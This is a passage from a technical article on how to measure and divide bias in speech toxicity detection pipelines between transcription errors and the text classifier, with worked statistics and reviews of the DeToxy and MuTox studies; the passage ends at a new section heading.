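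The mixture also varies by language. Spanish often marks gender in word endings, so an ordinary Spanish sentence can count as a group mention in more ways than an English one. Bell and colleagues excluded the masculine forms that Spanish uses by default for mixed groups, but a difference in FPR between the two languages could still partly reflect grammar. For the sermons, the annotators debated at length whether to assign a gender to religious figures. They also struggled to separate ethnic groups from nationalities and speakers of a language. Their final list of racial and ethnic groups includes "Russian", "English" and "German" alongside "Black" and "Arab".

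A developer should therefore report the FPR separately for pronouns and gendered endings, for everyday nouns such as "woman" and "guy", and for terms that name a sexuality, religion, ethnicity or disability. If there are enough clips, "gay" and "Muslim" should each have their own figure. With 6 false alarms in 20 clips, the true rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 54%, so the developer will usually need to find more recordings that contain the important terms.

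To make this sorting possible, annotators should write down the exact word they heard as well as the group. The developer can then check how often the ASR software correctly transcribed words such as "Muslim" or "Rohingya", which is useful even before running any classifier.

### Correcting the transcript

Bell and colleagues showed annotators the automatic transcript after the other questions and had them correct it if it didn't match the audio. The annotators corrected 21% of the transcripts, about 410 of the 1,954. The other 79% get the same score whether the classifier runs on the automatic or the corrected transcripts, because the text is identical. Any difference between the two runs must therefore come from the corrected clips, many of which are toxic or mention no group.

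It therefore matters that the annotators found the errors. People who see a draft before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Fraser (2017), in *Assisting listeners to hear words that aren't there*, played people an indistinct covert recording from a murder trial and suggested a made-up phrase that vaguely fitted the sound. A very high proportion then heard the phrase. Most clips in a toxicity test are much clearer, but errors are most likely where the audio is poor.

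*Don't Count on ASR to Transcribe for You* (Levit, Huang and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in ordinary transcription work. Showing transcribers the software's output biases their transcripts and makes it difficult to measure whether a new recognizer is better than the old one. In a test set for false alarms, every error that the annotators overlook appears in both the automatic and the corrected transcript, so any false alarm it causes is attributed to the classifier. Overlooked errors usually make transcription look like a smaller source of false alarms than it is. Anchoring would therefore help produce a result like that of Bell and colleagues, who found that correction barely changed the FPR.

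Their interface may have added to the risk by making it extra work to report an error. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested a similar arrangement in which people checked AI-generated annotations of emission tables. When participants had to supply a correction for each entry they marked as wrong, they made significantly fewer corrections and left more errors in place, though they also changed fewer entries that were already right. Participants with a more negative attitude toward AI were more accurate overall because they overlooked fewer errors. Bell and colleagues' annotators were researchers with a stake in the dataset, so they may have been more careful than hired workers.

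Even a high rate of editing would not show that annotators worked independently of the software's draft. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that annotators labeling video left only 24% of the software's suggested segments unchanged, but cautions that their edits may still have followed the structure the software proposed. Similarly, someone who corrects an error involving "bitch" in a transcript can easily miss that a "not" was left out.

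Research on grammatical annotation has produced conflicting results. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that people produced lower-quality annotations when they edited a parser's output than when they started from scratch. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) found that starting from the output of a highly accurate parser saved time and made annotations more consistent without reducing their quality. A good draft may therefore do little harm, but neither study involved listening to speech.

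A rough calculation gives some reason to suspect overlooked errors in MuTox. Its English clips last just under four seconds on average, enough for perhaps ten words. If the transcriber got 5% of words wrong and errors were independent, about 40% of ten-word transcripts would contain at least one. Under the same assumptions, Bell and colleagues' figure of 21% corresponds to an error rate of only 2.3%. This is weak evidence, though, because errors tend to cluster, which lowers the share of affected clips, and annotators may reasonably have ignored missing fillers.

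In *End-to-End Crowdsourcing Approach for Unbiased High-Quality Transcription of Speech*, Levit and Chang propose having people transcribe the audio without a draft, then having judges choose among the resulting versions. In a related experiment by Levit and colleagues, where a separate crowd did the choosing, this worked better than the usual method of showing transcribers a draft.

Making new transcripts for every clip is expensive, but a developer can limit the work to the benign clips that mention a group and a random sample of the rest. Comparing the new transcripts with the corrected ones shows how many errors the annotators missed. If the missed errors include group terms, insults or negations, the remaining clips need new transcripts too.

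For this comparison, the annotators should also write exactly what the speaker said and leave harmless spelling differences alone. If an annotator changes "gonna" to "going to" or replaces dialect grammar with standard English, the classifier's score may change even though the transcription software made no error.

### Settling disagreements

Bell and colleagues first took a majority vote on each question. Each annotator then reviewed the results alone and flagged any they disagreed with. The three annotators for each language met to discuss the flagged clips and any clips on which all three had given different answers.

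All three had initially agreed about toxicity on 66% of the clips. Two of three agreed on 32%, and all three gave different answers on the remaining 2%. The 66% is partly explained by most clips being harmless. About 18% of these clips were toxic according to MuTox's original labels, and if three people each marked 18% as toxic at random, all three would still agree on about 55%.

The discussions covered only 7% of the clips, so for at least another 27%, the final label is a majority vote that the dissenting annotator saw again and let stand. Some toxic clips have probably been labeled benign, and correct flags on them count as false alarms. These labeling errors affect the size of the FPR gap more than the comparison between transcripts, because both runs use the same labels and a mislabeled clip whose transcript didn't change contributes equally to both.

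Larger projects usually settle for a vote when annotators disagree. For *ToxicTone* (2025), a Mandarin dataset, four annotators judged each clip and a fifth broke ties. This took 11 people about 900 hours in all. With 2,000 clips, annotators can feasibly discuss their disagreements. Discussion helps most with unusual cases, such as quotations and religious figures, and an audit of group mentions often depends on these.

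All three annotators agreed on the transcript for about 85% of clips, and only 5% needed further review. But they had all started from the same draft, so some of this agreement could come from overlooking the same errors. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the corrected transcripts are accurate.

After all the reviews, 40 clips kept the label "Cannot say", meaning the annotators agreed that they could not determine the toxicity, and 8 ended with "No consensus". A developer should report these 48 ambiguous samples separately and leave them out of the main FPR, because nobody has judged them benign. The drawback of leaving them out is that they include reclaimed slurs, and a text classifier may be especially likely to flag harmless uses of these.

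Seven transcripts also remained in dispute. The developer can run the classifier on each proposed version of a transcript. If the classifier makes the same decision on all of them, the dispute doesn't affect the false positive rate.

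## Running the comparison and dividing the gap

Running the classifier on corrected transcripts shows how the pipeline would behave with a perfect transcriber, without anybody having to build one.

### Simulating a better component

Engineers can use this approach on any system whose parts pass readable output to one another. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues applied it to photo-captioning software in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017). A detector lists words for what it finds in the photo, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a "reranker" picks the best one.

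Crowd workers first rated the software's captions for 1,000 photos. In other tasks, workers then corrected the output of one component, such as by deleting an object that wasn't in the photo. The researchers fed the corrected output back into the system, let the remaining components run as usual, and had workers rate the new captions.

At the start, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's word lists alone raised this to 68.0%, removing clumsy or implausible captions from the language model's output alone raised it to 59.3%, and choosing a better caption from the reranker's top ten alone raised it to 73.6%. With all three corrections, it reached 86.9%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker, so the experiment, which cost $1,850, showed that they had been wrong about where to spend their effort.

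Correcting the input sometimes made the output worse. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the language model gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it wrote about a person instead. Correct transcripts can have similar effects. *GSLM2* (2026) reports that a text language model did worse on automatic transcripts than on the true text in two tests. It did better on the automatic transcripts in a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, apparently because they contained cues unrelated to grammar.

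A corrected transcript also simulates a perfect transcriber, but no available transcriber is perfect. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing an imperfect repair by applying only some of the corrections. A developer who hopes that a new transcriber will avoid half of the errors could apply a random half of the corrections, although the errors the new transcriber still makes may differ in kind from those left uncorrected.

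### Why separate tests of each part are not enough

Research on fairness gives good reasons to do the combined run, even though it might seem easier to just measure the transcriber's error rate on both kinds of clip and test the classifier on written sentences. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that parts that are fair on their own can form an unfair system, and that parts that look unfair can form a fair one.

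One of their examples is online advertising. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids half of the time to show each its advertisement. A grocery service bids 80% of the time for the first person and 20% for the second, because their shopping habits differ, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. The first person then sees the job advertisement 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and the second 40% (0.8 × 0.5), although the employer bid equally often for both.

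In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) studied hiring in two stages, an interview and a final decision. They found that fairness at each stage makes the whole process fair if the interview stage gives equal chances to people who would be good at the job. If the interview stage only gives equal chances to people with good résumés, it can still shut out capable applicants who never had help writing one. Similarly, a transcriber with the same WER on clips with and without group mentions can look fair but get more of the important words wrong in clips that mention a group.

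Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) showed in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that even two stages can produce any degree of unfairness. They add that evaluating the pipeline as a whole would catch this unfairness but would give no explicit guidance on designing the components. A developer therefore needs to measure the gap for the whole pipeline and then divide it between the stages. The theorems are about selecting people, some of whom drop out between stages, whereas every clip reaches the classifier. They show that such unfairness is possible, but they don't establish how often it occurs in speech.

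Transcription errors also may not be random, so a developer can't assume they cancel out when one FPR is subtracted from the other. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) examined software that labels who is speaking in recordings from devices worn by children. In 6,638 short clips, human annotators' labels showed no correlation between how much the child wearing the device vocalized and how much other children did (−0.01). One program's labels gave 0.39 and another's gave 0.07. The researchers attribute such differences to the programs confusing one kind of speaker with another. Two transcribers could likewise produce different FPR gaps from the same audio.

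### The steps and the formula

The comparison works only if nothing but the transcript changes between the two runs.

1. Choose one version of the classifier and set its threshold, using automatic transcripts of clips outside the test set.
2. Score the automatic and the corrected transcript of every clip. Treat capitals and punctuation the same way in both, since they can affect the score.
3. Apply the same threshold to all the scores. For each clip, record both flags, the annotators' labels and the recording it came from.
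4. Among the benign clips, calculate the FPR with and without a group mention for each kind of transcript. This gives four rates and two FPR gaps.
5. For clips with a group mention, count how many flags disappeared after correction and how many new ones appeared. Do the same for the other clips.

Bell and colleagues used MuTox's validation clips to set thresholds separately for English and Spanish. They chose thresholds at which each classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are right, matched that of the word-list classifier ETOX. They corrected transcripts only for the test clips, so they presumably kept the same thresholds for the corrected transcripts.

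The toxic clips do not affect the FPR gap, but they are worth scoring too because their scores show whether correction helps the classifier catch real abuse.

Write G(asr) for the FPR gap on automatic transcripts and G(corrected) for the gap on corrected ones. Then

G(asr) = G(corrected) + [G(asr) − G(corrected)]

G(corrected) is the classifier part, and the difference in brackets is the transcription part. The two parts always add up to the full gap because G(corrected) cancels out, so their adding up is not evidence that the division is right. The accuracy of the division depends on the quality of the corrections and on keeping the classifier fixed.

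### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 benign clips, 300 of them with a group mention. The classifier produces these results:

| | With a group mention (300 clips) | Without (700 clips) | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags on automatic transcripts | 45 (15%) | 42 (6%) | 9 points |
| Flags removed by correction | 6 | 10 | |
| Flags added by correction | 3 | 3 | |
| Flags on corrected transcripts | 42 (14%) | 35 (5%) | 9 points |

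Correcting the transcripts lowers both FPRs by one point and leaves the gap at 9 points, so the classifier part is 9 points and the transcription part is 0. A better transcriber would prevent ten false alarms in this set, which may be reason enough to buy one, but harmless remarks about groups would still be flagged more often than other harmless remarks, by the same margin.

Correcting the transcripts lowers the FPR from 15% to 14% for clips with a group mention and from 6% to 5% for clips without one, so the gap stays at 9 points. A developer who looked only at clips with a mention would see the FPR fall and might wrongly attribute some of the bias to the transcriber. Dividing one FPR by the other could lead to the opposite mistake, that transcription errors had been reducing the bias, because the ratio rises from 2.5 to 2.8. It rises only because the base rate is lower while the gap is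 unchanged.

The transcription part can also be negative. If correction had removed three flags from the clips with a mention and added six, their FPR would have risen to 16% and the gap to 11 points. The classifier part would be 11 points and the transcription part −2, because transcription errors had been masking some of the classifier's bias. The classifier would then account for 122% of the original gap, which makes little sense as a share, so it is better to report the parts in percentage points.

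### How far correction can move the rate

Many classifiers are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same text the same score, so correction can change flags only on clips whose transcripts changed. If annotators corrected a share *k* of the transcripts in a set of clips, then

|FPR on automatic transcripts − FPR on corrected transcripts| ≤ *k*

Bell and colleagues' annotators corrected 21% of all transcripts. If they corrected the same share of benign clips with a group mention, correction could change the FPR for those clips by at most 21 points. The gap could change by up to 42 points, because one FPR could fall by 21 points while the other rose by 21.

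A developer can find a tighter limit before running the classifier a second time. Suppose annotators corrected 63 of the 300 transcripts with a group mention, and the classifier had flagged 12 of those 63 clips. Its other 33 flags are on clips whose text stays the same, so they will remain. Correction can remove at most 12 of the 45 flags, so the FPR can't fall below 11% (33 of 300). The FPR could rise by up to 17 points if the other 51 corrected clips all gained a flag.

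*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared Ultravox, a language model that takes speech as input, with a pipeline that passed ASR transcripts to a similar text model. Both systems sorted news stories by topic. Of the stories that both got wrong, 81% had been transcribed correctly, so a better transcriber would not have helped the pipeline with those.

The limit does not hold if the classifier can give the same text different scores, as large language models sometimes do. A developer can check for this by running the classifier twice on the automatic transcripts. If 1% of the flags change between identical runs, about 3 of the 300 clips with a mention will change flags even though their text is the same, which is as large as the net effect of correction in the worked example. Scoring each distinct text once and using that score in both runs prevents such changes on clips with unchanged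 transcripts. For corrected clips, the developer should average several scores.

### Could the change be chance?

In the worked example, correction removed six flags and added three among the clips with a group mention. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, asks how surprising this split would be if correction were as likely to add a flag as to remove one. It ignores the 291 clips whose flag stayed the same. Under that assumption, the number of added flags behaves like the number of heads in nine coin tosses, and the probability of three heads or fewer is

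(1 + 9 + 36 + 84) / 512 ≈ 0.254

Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.51. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time, so the observed split is no evidence that correction tends to lower the FPR.

This exact version of the test is rather conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, examined 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At the 5% level, the exact test never had a false positive rate above 3.7%, which makes it more likely to miss real differences. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here that probability is 84/512, so the p-value falls from 0.51 to 0.34. Both values are well above 0.05, but in other cases the choice of version can change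 the conclusion. In a medical study of 21 children that they reanalyzed, one child changed in one direction and seven in the other, which gave an exact p-value of 0.070 and a mid-p value of 0.039.

Only changed flags count in this test, so a large test set may still provide little evidence. If correction removes five flags and adds none, the exact p-value is 0.0625, whether the set has 300 clips or 3,000.

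McNemar's test also can't be used on the gap, because it tests one set of clips at a time. Among the 700 clips without a group mention, correction removed ten flags and added three, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.09. Both FPRs fell by exactly one point, so the difference between 0.09 and 0.51 doesn't mean that correction helped these clips more.

A bootstrap estimates how much the difference between the two gaps would vary from one test set to another. The developer draws recordings at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. The developer then takes all the benign clips from the drawn recordings, with both flags for each, and recalculates G(asr) − G(corrected). After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the transcription part.

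Drawing whole recordings matters because clips from the same recording often share a speaker, a microphone and a topic. If the ASR software keeps mishearing a word that a preacher often uses, six changed flags may all come from one sermon. Drawing clips one by one would treat them as six separate pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow. The MuTox clip identifiers that Bell and colleagues list appear to combine a recording code with start and end times, so a developer could probably use them to group the clips by recording.

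If every clip in the worked example came from a different recording, a quick calculation could replace the bootstrap. Count each removed flag as 1, each added flag as −1 and each unchanged flag as 0. The variance of these values is 0.0299 for clips with a group mention and 0.0185 for the rest, so the standard error of the transcription part is

√(0.0299/300 + 0.0185/700) ≈ 0.011

The 95% interval is about ±2.2 percentage points. It would be about ±6 points if the developer treated the two runs as unrelated samples instead of pairing the two flags for each clip.

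The classifier part needs an interval too, and the same kind of calculation gives roughly 5 to 13 points. This test set therefore provides good evidence that the classifier is biased, but not a precise estimate of the bias.

### When the order of repair matters

The transcription part measures what correct transcripts would achieve with the present classifier. They may achieve more or less once somebody has improved the classifier. To find out, the developer needs four runs, as in this invented example:

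| FPR gap | Original classifier | Repaired classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcripts | 9 points | 4 points |
| Corrected transcripts | 8 points | 1 point |

If the developer corrects the transcripts first, the gap falls by 1 point, from 9 to 8. If the developer repairs the classifier first, correcting the transcripts then lowers the gap by 3 points, from 4 to 1. Repairing the classifier lowers the gap by 5 points if done first and by 7 if done second.

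This could happen if transcription errors both create and hide false alarms. Suppose that words misheard as insults add 3 points to the gap, while lost group terms subtract 2 by hiding the classifier's bias. Correcting the transcripts removes the false insults but also restores the group terms, so the gap shrinks by only 1 point. With a repaired classifier, which doesn't react to those terms, correction shrinks the gap by the full 3 points.

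Conversely, if most of the false alarms from transcription errors also depend on the classifier's bias, repairing the classifier will prevent many of them. Correcting the transcripts will then prevent fewer false alarms than it would have with the original classifier.

Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, used four runs of this kind to study repairs proposed by language models. Each proposal selected records in a database or traffic model and specified a change to them. Ye and Hu replaced the selection, the change or both with the correct version. They measured the interaction as the gain from both replacements minus the gains from each alone. In the example above, the interaction is 8 − 1 − 5 = 2 points, which means that each repair helps more when the other is also made. In the database tests, correcting only the change made 17 of 108 proposals worse. All 17 had selected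 records that weren't faulty, and the correct change was stronger than the proposed one, so it did more damage to those records.

Economists have the same difficulty when they divide an outcome among several causes. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain that the shares often depend on the order in which the analyst removes the causes, and they recommend a method based on the Shapley value. This comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players by averaging what each adds over every possible order of joining. With two repairs there are only two orders:

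transcription: (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 points

classifier: (5 + 7) / 2 = 6 points

Together they account for the 8 points that the two repairs remove when combined. The last point remains. The simple formula, which needs only the runs with the original classifier, instead attributes 1 point to transcription and 8 to the classifier.

The Shapley value divides responsibility fairly, but it doesn't predict the result of any single decision. Here, correcting the transcripts gains 1 point now or 3 points later, rather than the average of 2, so it is best to report all four gaps alongside the averages.

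People can correct the transcripts, but a repaired classifier is harder to obtain. Replacing the classifier's decisions with the annotators' labels would leave no benign clip flagged, so the gap would be zero by definition. One option is to retrain the classifier on more balanced data, as Dixon and colleagues did. Another is to follow Nushi and colleagues and ask people who have not heard the audio to judge the transcripts as text. They would probably still flag "bitch towel", but they should be less likely than the classifier to flag "my neighbour is a Muslim".

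A biased classifier can also completely hide the value of better transcripts. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested investment software that first estimates the state of a simulated market and then generates scenarios from it. The estimates were poor, but replacing them with the true state brought no detectable improvement because the scenario generator lost most of this information. Alzahrani calls such a result "unresolved" and does not conclude that the estimator is fine. Similarly, if a classifier gives every sentence with the word "Muslim" a score of 0.95, correcting the other words in the sentence does not change the score. Errors in those words may start to matter once the classifier is repaired.

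Estimating the interaction takes a lot of data because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four measured gaps. Alzahrani repeated a similar experiment on six simulated markets, and the interval for the interaction still included zero.

Real repairs may turn out differently from simulated ones. A developer who installs a better transcriber may also retrain the classifier on its output. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make a later model worse even after retraining. This can happen when the improvement reduces errors that don't matter to the later model but adds some that do. They observed the problem in a system that detects cars and pedestrians. The developer should therefore measure the gap again after any real change to the pipeline.

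### Mistakes that change the answer

Adjusting the threshold between the two runs can make transcription seem more or less important than it is. In the worked example, correction reduces false alarms from 87 to 77. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold for the corrected transcripts until there are 87 again, perhaps to make the comparison look fair. If 7 of the 10 new false alarms mention a group, the FPRs become 16.3% and 5.4%, and the gap grows from 9 points to nearly 11. The transcription part then appears to be about −2 points when it is zero.

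The developer can check the comparison by looking at clips whose two transcripts are identical. With a deterministic classifier and a fixed threshold, none of their flags should change. If some do, the developer has probably moved the threshold, cleaned the two sets of text differently, or used an online service whose owner updated the model between runs. To see how the result depends on the threshold, the developer can repeat the comparison at several values, using the same value for both transcripts each time.

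Reporting only the net change hides how much transcription matters for individual clips. A fall from 45 flags to 42 could mean that correction removed three flags and added none, or that it removed 30 and added 27. In the second case, transcription errors decide the outcome for 57 of the 300 clips, and the net change is small only because the added and removed flags nearly cancel. A different transcriber could easily produce a different net change.

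In *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) collected 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, and had Google's Gemini model answer them from automatic transcripts and from text that people had checked. Gemini also graded the answers from 1 to 5. With automatic transcripts, 11.9% of the answers got a lower grade than with the checked text, 4.8% got a higher one and 83.3% got the same. In one of the worse cases, a transcription error in a question about the cause of ringworm led Gemini to answer "heat" instead of "fungus".

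The average grade fell only from 3.63 to 3.40, but we can tell little from this about how many answers changed. In another of their tests, which used English translations of the questions, the average fell by just 0.11, yet more than a third of the answers changed, with 18.8% getting worse and 16.5% getting better. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the input, because Gemini might answer or grade the same question differently on a second attempt.

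The transcripts in *VākQA* had a WER of 30%, and the questions averaged seven words, so most transcripts probably contained an error. Five out of six answers still got the same grade. The share of transcripts corrected is an upper limit on the share of results that change, which can be far smaller.

A third mistake is to read zero false alarms in a small group as an FPR of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent clips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/*n*. Bell and colleagues found that Detoxify and the version of MuTox's classifier that takes audio flagged none of the ambiguous samples. There were only 48 of these, so the upper limit is about 6%. For a group with 20 benign clips, the limit is 15%, the same as the FPR for all clips with a mention in the worked example. If the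 clips come from only a few recordings, they aren't independent, and the limit should be higher.

The 3/*n* rule also helps when correction changes no flags. A bootstrap would then give an interval from zero to zero, because every redrawn test set also contains no changes. Under the rule, if none of 300 independent clips changed, up to 1% might change in a larger sample.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. In the worked example, the best estimate of the transcription part is zero, but the interval reaches 2.2 points, almost a quarter of the gap. Bell and colleagues report similar rates but ran no significance tests because they considered their study exploratory, so readers can't tell how large a transcription effect the study might have missed.

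To claim that transcription makes no important difference, the developer should decide in advance how large the transcription part of the gap must be to matter, then check that the whole interval lies below that limit. The 1,000 clips in the worked example would be enough for a limit of 3 points but not for a limit of 1 point. Halving the interval takes four times as many clips, so even 4,000 would be slightly too few for the 1-point limit.

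## What correcting the transcripts changed in the experiments

Two published studies come close to the comparison described above. Both ran the same classifiers on automatic transcripts and on better ones, and both looked separately at speech likely to cause false alarms. In each study, better transcripts improved overall results but hardly changed results on that speech. Neither study reports the FPR gap on both kinds of transcript, so how much of the gap comes from transcription errors has to be inferred from related figures.

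### DeToxy and its trigger words

*DeToxy* (Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues, 2022) presented the first public dataset of English speech labeled for toxicity. The dataset has more than two million utterances from 11 older collections, including Common Voice, phone calls, podcasts and acted conversations.

The team had described an earlier version in *Speech Toxicity Analysis* (2021). They ran a text classifier over candidate collections and kept those in which it flagged at least 10% of the utterances. Three annotators then judged the utterances from sound and text together, and by majority vote labelled 4,937 of them, about 0.24%, as toxic. Taken literally, these figures mean that at least 97% of the classifier's flags were false alarms, though the paper doesn't report how many involved group names.

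Ghosh and colleagues built a smaller set, DeToxy-B, from all 4,937 toxic utterances and 9,994 of the others. Their cascaded pipelines transcribed speech with versions of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained first on untranscribed audio and then on transcribed speech. Their word error rates were 27% to 43%, far higher than those of today's best systems. The text classifiers were versions of Google's language model BERT, trained either on written comments from Civil Comments or on DeToxy-B. The researchers ran the classifiers on both the automatic transcripts and the human transcripts that came with the collections.

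The experiments used two tests. The ordinary one mixed toxic and non-toxic utterances. The other used only non-toxic utterances, each containing at least one "trigger term" from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech. A classifier that had learned to treat certain words as proof of abuse should do badly on this second test.

Ghosh and colleagues scored both tests by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding toxic speech and one for finding non-toxic speech. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of toxic clips that the system flags) and is low if either is low.

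| Classifier trained on | Test | Automatic transcripts (ASR tuned on LibriSpeech) | Human transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeToxy-B | Ordinary | 0.744 | 0.934 |
| DeToxy-B | Trigger terms | 0.484 | 0.492 |
| Civil Comments | Trigger terms | 0.281 | 0.258 |

Human transcripts helped a lot on the ordinary test, as expected given that LibriSpeech consists of audiobook readings, which sound little like phone calls. On the trigger test, they barely helped the DeToxy-B classifier, and the Civil Comments classifier did slightly worse with them.

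The four trigger scores compare two classifiers on two kinds of transcript, which helps a developer decide whether to fix the classifier or the transcripts first. Replacing the Civil Comments classifier with the DeToxy-B one raised the score by 0.203 on automatic transcripts and by 0.234 on human ones. Replacing automatic transcripts with human ones changed the score by −0.023 with the Civil Comments classifier and by +0.008 with the DeToxy-B one. Regardless of exactly what the scores measure, the choice of training data affected them about ten times as much as the choice of transcript.

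The fall from 0.281 to 0.258 is small, but it is what we would expect if the classifier was biased against trigger words and transcription errors had removed some of them. Some independent evidence suggests that ASR software gets such words wrong more often than others. In *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection*, An, Lee and colleagues (2024) had ten people read out 300 sentences from a dataset of online posts. Whisper got 17.5% of all words wrong, but 30.3% of the words that annotators had marked as evidence of hate speech. In one case it transcribed an ethnic slur as "cake". When a speech synthesizer read the sentences instead, both error rates were lower (8.5% and 18.3%), but the ratio between them was higher.

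### What limits the DeToxy result

Changing the training data affected more than how the classifier handled trigger words. Civil Comments consists of written comments, while DeToxy-B consists of speech from the same collections as the test set, so the second classifier might have done better on any set of spoken utterances. Ghosh and colleagues also took trigger terms into account when they assembled DeToxy-B. This may have given the classifier more harmless examples of those terms, which is the remedy Dixon and colleagues applied to Wikipedia comments, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of training on data from the same domain as the test.

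In the 2021 version, the two effects went in opposite directions. The transcriber had been tuned on phone calls and had an average word error rate of 28%. With its transcripts, the DeToxy-B classifier, which was trained on speech, did much worse than the Civil Comments classifier on the ordinary test (0.54 against 0.73) but better on the trigger test (0.45 against 0.33). A system that never flags anything would score about 0.40 on a test with DeToxy-B's mixture of toxic and non-toxic speech, so a score of 0.54 may well mean that the classifier flagged very little. That would also have improved its result on harmless utterances. This explanation doesn't fit the 2022 results, where the DeToxy-B classifier scored 0.934 on human transcripts of the ordinary test.

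Some of the "human" transcripts may also have been automatic. According to Ghosh and colleagues' 2021 paper, the researchers used wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe collections that had no transcripts. Utterances from those collections would have had transcription errors in both versions, which would make those errors look less important than they were.

The bigger difficulty is that trigger terms are not the same as group mentions. If the lexicon lists an animal's name because racists use it as an insult, the trigger test can include a harmless remark about seeing that animal at the zoo, but it can include "My neighbour is a Muslim" only if "Muslim" is also listed. The test also has no matching set of harmless utterances without trigger terms, so the gap in results between the two cannot be calculated.

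### Why the trigger scores are not false positive rates

It is tempting to convert the trigger scores into false positive rates (FPRs), because on a set with only benign samples there is an exact formula. Such a set has no toxic speech to find, so once the system flags anything, its F1 for toxic speech is 0. For non-toxic speech the precision is 1, since everything that the system passes really is harmless, and the recall is 1 − FPR. This gives

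macro-F1 = (1 − FPR) / (2 − FPR)

The resulting macro-F1 cannot fall between 0.5 and 1. It is below 0.5 if there is even one false alarm. If there are none, F1 for toxic speech is zero divided by zero, and the software reports a macro-F1 of either 0.5 or 1, depending on its conventions.

Yet two of the models that Ghosh and colleagues trained directly on audio scored 0.510 and 0.540 on the trigger test. The 2021 version has the same problem, with scores of 0.51 and 0.57. Either the trigger set contained some toxic utterances or the researchers calculated the scores in another way. The 2021 paper describes the set once as non-toxic utterances with trigger terms and once as the part of the test set that contains such terms, which could include toxic utterances.

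Even a few toxic utterances would make the conversion useless. Suppose the set has 495 benign utterances and 5 toxic ones, and the system flags 30 of the benign ones. Its macro-F1 is 0.48 if it misses all 5 toxic utterances and 0.56 if it catches 3 of them, with the same 30 false alarms in both cases.

The formula still shows that a small rise in macro-F1 near the top of the scale can reflect a large drop in false positives. On a purely benign set, halving the FPR from 10% to 5% would raise macro-F1 only from 0.474 to 0.487. The DeToxy-B classifier's rise from 0.484 to 0.492 is much smaller than the jump of 0.19 on the ordinary test, but it would cover half the distance to the maximum of 0.5. This result therefore can't show that transcription errors were unimportant for the better classifier. The result for the Civil Comments classifier is more informative, because its score was far below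 0.5 and had plenty of room to rise, yet it fell when the errors were removed.

### False alarms in MuTox

Bell and colleagues measured FPR directly, on their annotated MuTox clips. They first ran three text classifiers on Whisper's transcripts.

ETOX, the word list, covers 200 languages and flags any sentence containing a listed word, whatever the word means there. The multilingual version of Detoxify is a neural network trained on Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments, which its developers had translated by machine. MuTox-ASR was trained on text and on MuTox's own labeled speech. It turns a transcript into a list of numbers that represents the transcript's meaning, then scores that list.

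None of these detectors is strong. On MuTox's English test clips, Costa-jussà and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.75 for MuTox-ASR and 0.71 for Detoxify, where random guessing scores 0.5. Modern text classifiers do far better on written comments, so some of the false alarms in this experiment may be due to the detectors' general weakness rather than a particular bias.

Bell and colleagues show their rates as bars in charts without printing the values, so only the directions are certain:

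| Classifier | FPR on benign clips | When the clip mentions a group | Effect of correction on FPR for group mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | High | Rises | Little or none |
| MuTox-ASR | High | Rises | Little or none |
| Detoxify | Low | Falls | Little or none |

The labels on the chart comparing clips with and without group mentions stop at 20%, which gives a rough idea of what "high" means here.

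In the charts, MuTox-ASR's FPR was higher for clips that mention women, Muslims or Black people than for clips that mention no group, and higher still for clips that mention White people. Bell and colleagues had not expected the result for White people. Surana's text classifier also had an especially high error rate on comments about White people. Perhaps this is because people seldom call someone "white" unless the conversation is already about race.

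The researchers then reran all three classifiers on the corrected transcripts. F1 improved, and they called the improvement predictable in the text and marginal in the caption. The FPR on clips that mention groups hardly changed. They concluded that "refining transcription pipelines is unlikely to be a productive strategy" for reducing bias.

The chart behind this conclusion is hard to read. Its vertical axis runs from 0 to 1, although the FPRs are probably below 0.2 or not far above it. If correction had lowered a rate from 15% to 12%, one false alarm in five would have disappeared, but the bar would have shrunk by only 3% of the chart's height, which is less than a millimeter on a chart three centimeters tall. A change of this size would matter to an operator, but the paper could still have described it as "little to no impact".

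The published chart also has a labeling error. Its panels are titled "English" and "Spanish", but the axes and caption label them F1 and FPR. The caption is almost certainly right, since it matches the accompanying text. Each panel then presumably combines the two languages, which could partly hide an effect that occurs in only one of them.

### Does the conclusion follow?

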